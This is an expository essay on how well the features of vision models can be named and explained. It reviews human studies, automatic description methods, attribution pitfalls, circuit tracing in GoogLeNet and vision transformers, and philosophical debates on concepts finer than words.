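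The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer near the end of each model, with ten times as many features as the layer has units and 38 features active per patch. To test features that affect the models' decisions, they took 559 photographs from a wide range of categories and, for each one, picked the three features with the highest estimated contribution to the label. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

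For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and a heatmap of where the feature responded in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants could not answer either task by ruling out a wrong option, which the control with middle-ranked images had shown to be possible in the older choice task. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

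### Scoring a click and a description

To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph by covering random parts of it and recording how the feature's activation changed. A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a spot of average heat and 1 if it lands on the hottest spot. For hotter-than-average spots, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the share of the map that is cooler than the clicked spot and m is the share that is cooler than average. Suppose m is 0.80 and someone clicks on a spot hotter than 95% of the map. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. Below the average the score is 0.5 × p/m, so a spot hotter than only 40% of the map scores 0.25.

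Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks scattered at random would average only 0.35 in this example, because most of the map is cooler than average. But people don't click at random, and someone who always clicks on the main object may score well without understanding the feature. Differences between models are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

The researchers scored descriptions on their fit to the images and on agreement between people. To measure fit, they cut a small square around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how similar the description is to these crops. Descriptions compared with crops from other features average 0.19, which serves as the chance level. Agreement is how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Identical descriptions would score 1, but a score of 0.5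 does not mean that half the people agreed.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (out of 100) | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
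| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size at pointing, fit and agreement. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from text, also scored below ViT-B, so learning from text did not make features easier to describe.

The differences in fit look tiny partly because individual descriptions scored within a narrow range, from 0.13 to 0.35. In one of the researchers' examples, the description "stingray" scores 0.261 and the more precise "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29. That gap between a vague name and a precise one is wider than the gap between the best and worst models.

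The ranking also depends partly on how the researchers scored the responses. When they rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The result for fit was steadier when each of six other models replaced CLIP as the judge. ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models, and SigLIP still ranked last.

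A description can fit a feature well and still be wrong, as when "dog" is used to describe a feature that detects fur. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a stand-in, because there is no reliable way to check whether a sentence matches an internal feature of these vision models.

People's confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last for pointing and agreement and second to last for fit. Other researchers had treated its features as a reference for interpretable ones. Leavitt and Morcos warned about this risk.

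### Are compact features easier to name?

The best predictor of a model's scores was how compact its features are. A feature that responds only to a bird's eye gives people something definite to point to and name. If a feature responds faintly across half the photograph, they have to guess what the active regions have in common. Colin and colleagues measured compactness from the heatmaps:

H = (√n − (sum of the values) / √(sum of their squares)) / (√n − 1)

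Here n is the number of pixels. In a map of four pixels, the values (1, 0, 0, 0) give H = 1, because all the heat is in one place. The values (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59. Across the six models, average compactness correlated with pointing (0.91), fit (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

These correlations are strong, but each uses only six data points, one per model. They are weak evidence about single features, because a pattern in averages can reverse within each model. Suppose model A has two features with compactness 0.7 and 0.9, and people score 0.9 and 0.8 on them. Model B has two features with compactness 0.3 and 0.5, and people score 0.6 and 0.5. Model A has the higher average compactness and the higher average score, but within each model people score lower on the more compact feature. To find out whether compactness helps people name a feature, researchers would have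 to compare features within a model, or make a feature more compact and test it again.

Other properties could also explain the pattern. Models with higher scores tended to agree better with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. With so few models, the researchers can't separate this from compactness. They tried a second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, which should be high when the active pixels sit together. This measure correlated significantly only with agreement.

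Because the study covers only six models, its data are also compatible with either no relationship between performance and interpretability or a fairly strong trade-off. Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, so people need not give up one to get the other. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. For classifying images and outlining objects, all the correlations between performance and interpretability were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77.

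### Generating names automatically

The six sparse autoencoders in that study contain 42,240 features in total, far too many for people to name by hand. Automatic methods usually start from images that activate a unit strongly and generate a description of what the images share. A separate test then measures how well the description predicts the unit's activations on new images. Oikarinen and Weng tested their weighted lists this way.

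*Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) summarises two influential early methods. MILAN (2022) learned from people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons (here meaning whole channels) and generates a phrase from a new channel's 15 top-activating images. CLIP-Dissect (2023) picks a name from a list the user supplies, using CLIP to find the concept whose presence across many images best matches the channel's activations.

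Bai and colleagues wanted more complex descriptions than a fixed list allows, without training a new model. Their method captions the images that activate a channel most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method keeps the candidate whose pictures activate the channel most. In their tests, people chose this method's description as the best more than twice as often as they chose the strongest earlier method's.

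That advantage disappeared in a test that covered weaker responses. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used SigLIP to judge whether each name applied to each image, then measured how well those judgements correlated with the unit's activations. The table shows four of the methods the paper compared, including Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists, here reduced to one concept.

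| Method | How it finds a name | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Learns from human descriptions | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks from a list | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| *Describe-and-Dissect* | Captions images and summarises the captions | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Weighted list with one concept | Picks the concept that best predicts all activations | 0.241 | 0.297 |

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that *Describe-and-Dissect* generates descriptions that fit the top-activating images closely but are too specific for the rest.

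### Checking names with people

SigLIP can make mistakes, so *Beyond Top Activations* also had people judge the names. This study is the final version of the crowd-sourced comparison from 2025, with more images and more raters per name. It tests names from five methods for 100 units in each of the two models. For each name, three people judged each of 180 images.

A random sample of 180 photographs from ImageNet's validation set would usually contain none of a given class, because each class has only 50 of the set's 50,000 photographs. The researchers therefore used SigLIP's guesses and the unit's activations to pick images likely to affect the correlation, and weighted the results to correct for this selection.

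They also had to allow for wrong answers, since they estimated that each rater was wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of the images and two of three raters say that it is present. A majority vote would count it as present. But the probability that it really is there is

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) = 0.15

This is because the concept is absent from most images, so raters have many more chances to report it when it isn't there. Even if all three raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is only 0.66. The researchers used these probabilities instead of votes, though in the main results they replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

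As in the 2025 version, the weighted lists did best overall, but even the best correlations were only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. The names are probably somewhat better than this figure implies, because raters' errors lower the correlation and a yes-or-no judgment of whether a name applies can't match graded activations. Even so, someone who knew only the name could seldom predict how strongly a unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

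### Making pictures from a name

Another way to check a channel's name is to test how often pictures generated from that name activate the channel. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for each proposed name, using an image generator. One channel in a ResNet-18 had two candidate names. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, but pictures of "small round beards" only 26% of the time, so the second name was probably wrong.

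For ResNet-50, pictures made from the new method's names activated the channel being named about 86% of the time on average, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. The comparison is biased towards the new method, which discards names that fail this same test and leaves out channels that do not respond distinctively to anything. It is still useful to know that pictures made from earlier methods' names failed the test about half the time.

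Testing a name on generated pictures can show that it is too broad. If a channel responds only to spaniels, many pictures of a "dog" will leave it inactive. But a name that is too narrow passes this test easily, because pictures of a "spaniel" will activate a channel that responds to all dogs. Checking a name against top-activating images can catch names that are too narrow but tends to miss those that are too broad, so the two tests work better together than either does alone.

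### Predicting a feature's activations from captions

Most units in these comparisons are polysemantic, so sparse-autoencoder features might be easier to name. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues tested this by adapting a method from research on language models. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and asked a model to caption the textures, shapes and colours in each square.

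A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, using captions from five top-activating photographs and the feature's activation on each square, scaled from 0 to 10. In a separate step, the model used that description and captions from ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, to predict the feature's activation on every square. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

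One feature, from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, was described as responding to green vegetation. Predictions from this description had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations. Yet one of the squares the description was based on showed blue sky with clouds, and its activation was 6, as high as that of a leaf and higher than that of a patch of grass. Perhaps the feature responds to the background behind a bird, and "vegetation" describes only part of it. A description can therefore score well and still be too narrow. The correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 9 for several squares with a true activation of 5 did not lower it.

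Chiaburu and colleagues repeated the test in 27 settings, combining three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three sets of photographs. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions in one setting, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. Larger language models helped little beyond a certain size. Models with 4 billion and 26 billion parameters both scored 0.33, which suggests that the main difficulty lies in the captions or the features.

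These sparse autoencoders are unusual, however. One type had about half of its 12,288 features active at a time, another had a fifth, and the third had about 100 active. In the study by Colin and colleagues, only 38 of 7,680 features were active per patch for most models. The third type scored highest, but its averages were still only 0.28 to 0.43. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence about these autoencoders than about sparse autoencoders in general.

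The researchers checked whether the automatic score matches human judgement by having people do a similar task with the photographs themselves. The sixteen people who gave usable answers described two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted which squares of new photographs would activate each one. Across 14 photographs, people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The scores therefore seem to be related, but the relationship could be weak or very strong.

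The language model did better than the average person, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Both features are easy to put into words, and most participants named them correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the score also matches human judgement for features that people find hard to describe.

### What a caption can lose

A feature can get a low score without being obscure, because the language model receives only the captions, not the photograph, and can't describe anything the captions leave out. For example, if a feature responds to curves at 30° but not at 60°, and the captions call both "a curved line", the model can't include the angle in its description.

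| Square | True activation | Caption | Best prediction from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 30° | 8 | "a curved line" | 4 |
| Curve at 60° | 0 | "a curved line" | 4 |
| Wall | 0 | "a plain wall" | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | "a clear sky" | 0 |

The correlation here is 0.58, and no description could raise it because the captions don't distinguish the two curves. Yet the feature is simple, and a person could state it exactly.

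The captions in the experiment were often generic. Many began by saying the image was a close-up and ended by praising its beauty or intricate detail. Common words in the resulting descriptions were generic too. The grid also cuts through objects, so a beak that crosses a line may not be recognisable in either square. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the features and how much to errors along the way. They suggest giving the photographs directly to newer models that can process images, which would remove the need for captions.

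### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared their naming score with standard measures of sparse autoencoders and found no strong correlation with any of them. One of these measures, the similarity score from the earlier study of CLIP, rates a feature by how much the images that activate it resemble each other. The setting with the highest similarity score (0.106) had a naming score of only 0.16, while the setting with the highest naming score (0.43) had a similarity score of 0.001.

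Part of the disagreement may be due to arithmetic. As they define the similarity score, it adds up the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature, and divides by the number of pairs in the whole dataset. Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 identical photographs out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. Its score is

(10 × 9) / (1,000 × 999) = 0.00009

although its images could not be more alike. Rarely active features therefore score low however consistent they are, and the type of autoencoder with the fewest active features did have the lowest similarity scores. The two measures may still capture different things, but this comparison exaggerates the conflict.

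Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a more basic test of the measures by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Trained autoencoders should score much higher on a useful measure, but the similarity score barely changed. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on a separate measure of how well an autoencoder preserves which images are close to one another.

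### Starting from concepts that people have labelled

Klotz and colleagues avoid generated descriptions altogether. They start with photographs in which people have already marked what is present, such as a bird with a spotted breast, and look for features that are active in the same photographs. They count a feature as simply active or inactive. For example, suppose 100 photographs show a spotted breast, a feature is active in 80 photographs, and 60 are in both sets. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. The match score combines them:

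2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

One concept may be split across several features, so the procedure can combine up to three and treat the concept as present if any of them is active. These combinations matched concepts consistently better than single features did. A combination can capture spotted breasts, for example, when one feature covers them on small birds and another covers them on large birds. But the procedure can't represent a concept that requires two features to be active together. If one feature responds to spots and another to breasts, the combination is active for every breast, spotted or not.

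A feature could also match a description because two things tend to occur together. If birds with spotted breasts usually sit on branches, a branch feature may match "spotted breast". The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, for example changing a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. In the edited picture, a feature for spotted breasts should switch on and one for plain breasts should switch off, but a branch feature should not change. For photographs of everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object, such as umbrellas, and checked whether the matching features switched off.

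Trained autoencoders did much better on this test than untrained ones, which scored near zero. But they matched the labelled concepts far less well than classifiers trained directly to detect each concept from the same model activations. So the information was in the model, but the autoencoders had not isolated all of it in features that people have names for.

Using more features did not reliably solve this. The researchers tested autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. For one common type trained on the bird photographs, larger versions matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, the procedure can find one that matches a label better by responding to things that merely occur alongside it. In the everyday scenes, a better match with the labels did not indicate a better response to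 the edits.

This test starts with a concept and looks for features that match it, so a good result shows that some features track concepts such as "spotted breast" without showing that most features can be named. The result also depends on what the annotators chose to label. A feature that responds to the boundary between sharp detail and a blurred background would match nothing on a list of bird parts and colours, even if someone could describe it well.

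## Do named features add up to an explanation of a decision?

Suppose every feature did have a good name, and the features active for the Labrador photograph were "floppy ear", "snout" and "fur". The explanation "floppy ear, snout, fur, therefore Labrador" would leave out everything the network computes between the features and the label. Someone who knows all three names may still be unable to say how the network found the parts, how it combined them, or what would have changed the answer.

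Olah compares features to the variables in a computer program. To understand the line "y = x + 5", a reader needs to know what x and y stand for, but those meanings alone don't show that the program adds 5. A network's operations are in its weights, and researchers have to work them out separately from the features.

### The same list, three different rules

Three networks could detect the same three features, an ear, a snout and fur, but use them differently. Network A answers "Labrador" if at least two of them are present. Network B requires both the ear and the snout. Network C requires only fur.

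| Photograph | Features present | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | Ear, snout, fur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labrador with a hat over its ears | Snout, fur | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bronze statue of a Labrador | Ear, snout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fur coat | Fur | No | No | Yes |

For the first photograph, all three networks have the same active features and give the same answer, so we can't identify the network from the list of names. We can predict the other rows only if we know the rule.

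The arrangement of the parts matters too. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in GoogLeNet that responds to windows at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom. The description "wheels and windows" would fit an upside-down car equally well. They also traced the network's detection of dog heads to two mirrored pathways over several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later channels respond to either. A detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have the same list of parts but respond to different images.

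### Dividing the credit for a joint effect

Attribution seems to supply some of what the list lacks, because it gives each feature a share of the result. The trouble starts when features matter only in combination. Suppose a is 1 if the network detects an ear and 0 if not, b does the same for a snout, and the output is

y = max(0, 10a + 10b − 10)

The output is 10 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. There are several reasonable ways to divide the 10 between them.

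| Method | Ear | Snout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fall in output when the feature is removed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Add the ear first, then the snout | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Add the snout first, then the ear | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The first two methods assign twice as much credit as there is. The results of the next two depend entirely on the order, a problem known as path dependence. The average looks fair, but "5 for the ear" would lead a reader to expect an ear alone to be worth 5, when it is worth nothing. No pair of numbers can express that the output needs both features.

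The opposite case, where either feature is enough on its own, is worse. Suppose y is 10a + 10b, capped at 10. When both features are present, changing either one slightly or removing it makes no difference, so the first two methods give each feature zero credit, even though removing both would reduce the output from 10 to 0. Such cases also occur in real models. Olah and colleagues found circuits in GoogLeNet that implement AND, OR and XOR ("one or the other but not both") over visual features.

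Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which some gradient methods produced attributions that did not depend on the model. They regard efficient and accurate attribution as an open problem.

### Is attribution safer between neighbouring layers?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* anticipated the worry about path dependence. It argues that attribution between adjacent layers is reliable because the mapping between them is "essentially linear". For layers further apart, it cites experience that attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions from the input.

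The ear-and-snout example can test the first part of this reply, because a single channel in the next layer could compute it. Before that channel sets negative values to zero, its value is 10a + 10b − 10. The ear contributes exactly 10, the snout 10 and the constant −10. *Curve Detectors* uses attribution this way, multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight and stopping before the zeroing step. So the reply is right about what raised or lowered the sum, but this doesn't establish what made the channel active. The channel is active only when the sum is above zero, and here that required both features.

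GoogLeNet's adjacent layers also have a hidden step between them. Many channels belong to branches that first compress the previous layer into fewer channels and then combine those over a 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 area. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights to get one weight per connection, and they note that this ignores the step in between that sets negative values to zero. Suppose the compressed channel computes max(0, ear − grass) and the next layer doubles it. The multiplied weights are 2 for the ear and −2 for grass. With an ear activation of 1 and a grass activation of 3, these weights give a contribution of −4, but the true contribution is 0 because grass can cancel the ear but can't push the later channel any lower.

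This error may often be small. But the label is several layers after mixed4d, and each layer in between has its own thresholds. Even if the shares are exact for each step, we can't find out what would have happened without the ear just by multiplying them along the chain. The reply is therefore good support for studying one step at a time, but much weaker support for a display that credits a label to features several layers back.

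### How many concepts can people use?

An explanation that got all of this right could still be too long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of length on 125 participants. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. Each concept had a weight for each of four classes, and the display added up the weights into a score for each class. Participants also guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs of a class instead of concepts.

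| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people marked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the concept groups, a prediction counted as correct if the concepts people marked gave the model's class the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect marking would have led to the model's answer, and the display did the arithmetic, so the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. The concepts helped people hardly more than a few example photographs did.

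Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, based mostly on a separate question about preferences. When participants could trade length against correctness, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Their accuracy was nearly the same with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the marking task with 64, so the study didn't find a number of concepts at which understanding drops sharply. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Still, the methods the study examined used between 112 and 1,197 concepts, far more than most people would want to check.

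The study also gives reasons to distrust short lists. The researchers explained the same network twice, using two collections of labelled photographs. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. Some concepts were also harder for a simple classifier to detect than the class they were supposed to explain. "Toilet" and "shower" were both harder than "bathroom", so it is doubtful that the network recognises a toilet first and then infers a bathroom. These concepts may have been harder to detect partly because of how people labelled them, but a list like this could still describe what bathrooms contain rather than how the network recognises them.

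### How many concepts does a model need?

The number to compare with 32 depends on how much of the model's behaviour the explanation has to reproduce. *FaCT* (2025) tested image classifiers that make their decisions through learned concepts. These models could be more accurate on ImageNet when more concepts were active per image. But those concepts served all the classes at once, and far fewer were enough to cover 80% of the positive evidence for one class. That is encouraging, though the other 20% and the negative evidence could still decide the result when two classes have similar scores, as the collar did between "Labrador retriever" and "dingo".

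Some models need very few concepts to reach a decision. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image on a set of concepts and then computes its answer from those scores. A typical prediction uses about ten concepts. With only the three most important ones, the model is right 79.16% of the time, compared with 54.91% for three chosen at random. Removing the top three lowers accuracy to 12.87%. Here ten concepts, well under the limit of 32, explain nearly all of a decision. But the designers built the model to work this way, so it is not evidence that an ordinary network can be summarised so briefly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also reports that using fewer concepts per decision generally lowers accuracy.

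For ordinary networks, adding concepts to an explanation doesn't always make it more faithful. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested methods that extract concepts from a trained network. Some methods' explanations became no more faithful as the number of concepts rose. Two methods improved steadily, then levelled off.

Judging a set of concepts by how well it reproduces the model's answers is also risky. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with meaningless random combinations of activations. With enough of them, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck. To see why, suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 1, and someone labels their sum "beak" and their difference "tail". The two scores are 4 and 2. Half of their sum is 3 and half of their difference is 1, so the next layer can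 recover the original activations and give the original answer without using the names. In the same way, a long list of concepts can match the model's predictions because it keeps nearly all the information, whether or not any of the names are right.

### Reading the curve detectors' algorithm

The ten curve detectors in GoogLeNet's layer mixed3b are probably the best case of researchers stating a feature's mechanism as well as naming it. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

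A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier channel to each later one. Each weight sets how much activity in the earlier channel at that position raises or lowers the later channel's response. Olah and colleagues plotted these grids and found that when an early and a late curve detector prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights trace the curve. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation.

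This computation can be described in words as adding, at each point along an arc, the evidence for a short piece of curve bending the same way and subtracting the evidence for one bending the opposite way. In a simplified version with three points on the arc, each matching piece adds 2, each opposing piece subtracts 2, and the constant is −3.

| Image | Matching pieces | Opposing pieces | Sum | Response |
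|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fragment of the curve | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | 0 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Rippled texture | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the rippled texture would get the same response as the whole curve. The algorithm lets us predict both the response and the effect of deleting those weights, which we could not do from the name "curve detector" alone.

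In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used drawn curves to compare the learned detectors with the ones they had rebuilt by hand from this algorithm. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the verbal account, because omitting something essential would probably have produced detectors that behaved differently.

The account is incomplete, though. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. *Curve Detectors* found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a detector's response by several standard deviations, which nobody would expect from the algorithm as described in words.

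Curves suited this work unusually well. A computer can draw them at any angle and radius, so the researchers could vary one property at a time and knew the exact angle and radius of the curve in every image. A feature such as "floppy ear" can't be varied this precisely. The curve detectors also lie only a few layers from the input, so the researchers could trace every connection back to the pixels. Because the detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, understanding one explains much of how the others work.

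Even so, the team expected to need a week and spent months. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand for a single channel. The team replies that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the months on the details. That is reassuring for naming features but less so for stating mechanisms, where the details matter. Another worry is that the approach works only for features people would have guessed in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* responds with fifteen channels that nobody had expected. Like the curve detectors, however, those channels are in an early layer and detect a pattern that is easy to draw. The account explains how the network computes a feature, but "curve" is not one of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes, and the explanation stops long before any decision.

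### Tracing circuits in recent models

Newer methods trace whole decisions automatically. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers. These models consist of attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. For each class, the researchers took photographs that the model classified correctly and made copies, using an image editor to replace the object with plausible background. They then went through the connections between components one at a time, replacing each connection's activations with those from the edited copy. If this made little difference to the class score, they kept the replacement. The connections that kept their original activations form the circuit for that class.

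In a model called ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly perfect accuracy on photographs of the class. In that sense, a small part of the network accounts for almost the whole decision. But a tenth is still about 200 connections, since ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which gives roughly 2,000 connections under the researchers' rules. The components they connect also have no names. And because the background is the same in both versions of a photograph, the circuit accounts for the difference the object makes but explains little of what the background contributes.

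The researchers also repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, and found that two circuits shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They suggest that the model has several partly overlapping ways to reach the same answer. This is the "either is enough" problem again, because if two routes both work, the search can discard one and keep the other. If they are right, a perfect description of one circuit would cover only one of several mechanisms.

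Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace connections between features that people can try to name. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the MLP blocks compute instead of a single layer's activations. Its weights show how strongly one feature feeds another in a later layer. They multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together, because a strong connection hardly matters if they never are.

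To check these connections, they took the ten highest-ranked features for each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced their activations with average values.

| Model | Accuracy when intact | Without ten random features | Without the top ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

CLIP loses well over half of its accuracy when ten features are removed, so many of its correct decisions depend on them. DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, still gets 62% right when ten are removed, so for most of its correct decisions it either already uses other features or can fall back on them. Removing features shows that they matter, but not how the network combines them or whether the ten would be enough on their own.

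Chen and colleagues say the full circuit is too complex for people to interpret, so they reduce it. For a photograph of a school bus, the reduced diagram for CLIP runs from colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid", through "wheels" and "windows", to "working vehicle" and "school bus". This reads much more like an explanation than a sorted list does. But its connections again come from activation times gradient, which has the weaknesses described above. The method also adds up each feature's connections over all positions, so the diagram doesn't record whether the wheels were below the windows. And it covers attention only indirectly, although attention brings information from different patches together. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes one such gap visible by including a separate "error" node in the diagram for what its features fail to reproduce.

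These circuits can be useful before anyone has put them into words. Chen and colleagues used a dataset that leads a classifier to associate water birds with water and land birds with land. The classifier recognised only 48% of water birds photographed on land. The researchers traced one circuit for photographs with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds, then removed every feature that appeared in only one of the two. The procedure chose these features automatically, so nobody had to name them. Accuracy on water birds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

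## Why do some visual features resist words?

The procedure that improved the water-bird classifier could remove features that had no names, but an explanation in words needs names. People sometimes struggle to name a feature even when they have good pictures. They may lack a word for it, the unit may be badly chosen, or the feature may be unlike anything people have a concept for. Each problem needs a different remedy.

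### Ears, glitter and alien abstractions

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes three ways words can fail to capture what a vision model detects. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, and calling them all by that one name hides the differences between them. The column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water is a familiar sight, but most people have no word for it. And a network may learn abstractions so alien to people that natural language "would fail us entirely".

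The ears need only a more detailed description. "A long ear that hangs straight down past the jaw" distinguishes one detector from another that responds to short, half-folded ears, and measurements could make the description as exact as necessary. The column of light needs a word, and specialists in optics already have one, "glitter path", which anyone who has seen the light can learn at once. An alien abstraction needs a new concept, because nothing in people's experience gives a word for it meaning. Until they learn to recognize the pattern, a new word is no more informative than the channel's number.

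Only the ear example comes from detectors in GoogLeNet, since the light example is drawn from everyday sight. The article suggests that alien abstractions may exist but doesn't show one. Such abstractions would be hard to identify because a feature that seems alien at first may need only a name, as the high-low frequency detectors did.

Typical images, which the article recommends over words, keep details that a name would leave out, but viewers still have to work out which details matter.

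### More shades than colour words

Philosophers have debated a similar gap in human perception since 1982, when Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives the example of two chips in very similar shades, red27 and red29. Someone who isn't a colour expert can see that the chips differ but has only the concept "red" for both. If this is right, experience can represent more than a person has concepts for.

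John McDowell replied that Evans had overlooked the concepts people express by pointing. Someone who looks at the first chip and thinks "that shade" has a concept exactly as fine-grained as the shade, even without knowing a name for it. McDowell added that the person must be able to keep using the concept, at least briefly, after the chip is gone. Otherwise "that shade" would not express a thought about the colour.

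Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses this condition to argue against the reply. He describes a person who can always tell a triangle from a square when both are in view. Shown the same triangle ten more times, the person identifies it as the shape that was on the left before only five times. Kelly argues that this person lacks the concept "that shape", despite having seen the difference perfectly well. Something similar seems to happen with colours, because people can distinguish shades side by side that they can't recognise a moment later.

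Some of McDowell's defenders weaken the condition or drop it. In *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, Settegast (2023) concedes that most philosophers think McDowell lost this point, but argues that the objections confuse the form of experience with its content. On Settegast's view, experience and thought can share content, which reaches us through the senses in experience and through language in thought.

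The dispute makes it less surprising that a person can see what a set of pictures has in common but have no word for it. It also raises the possibility that pointing could partly replace a name. But the dispute is about human experience, so it can't settle what networks represent.

### Does "this pattern" explain anything?

Suppose a researcher shows someone a feature visualization and says, "The channel responds to this pattern." By Kelly's test, the viewer has a concept of the pattern if they can reliably pick it out again, which is close to what the clicking task of Colin and colleagues measures. A picture plus "this pattern" can therefore be enough for recognition. But it isn't an explanation in words, because someone who hears the sentence without seeing the picture can't tell which pattern it refers to.

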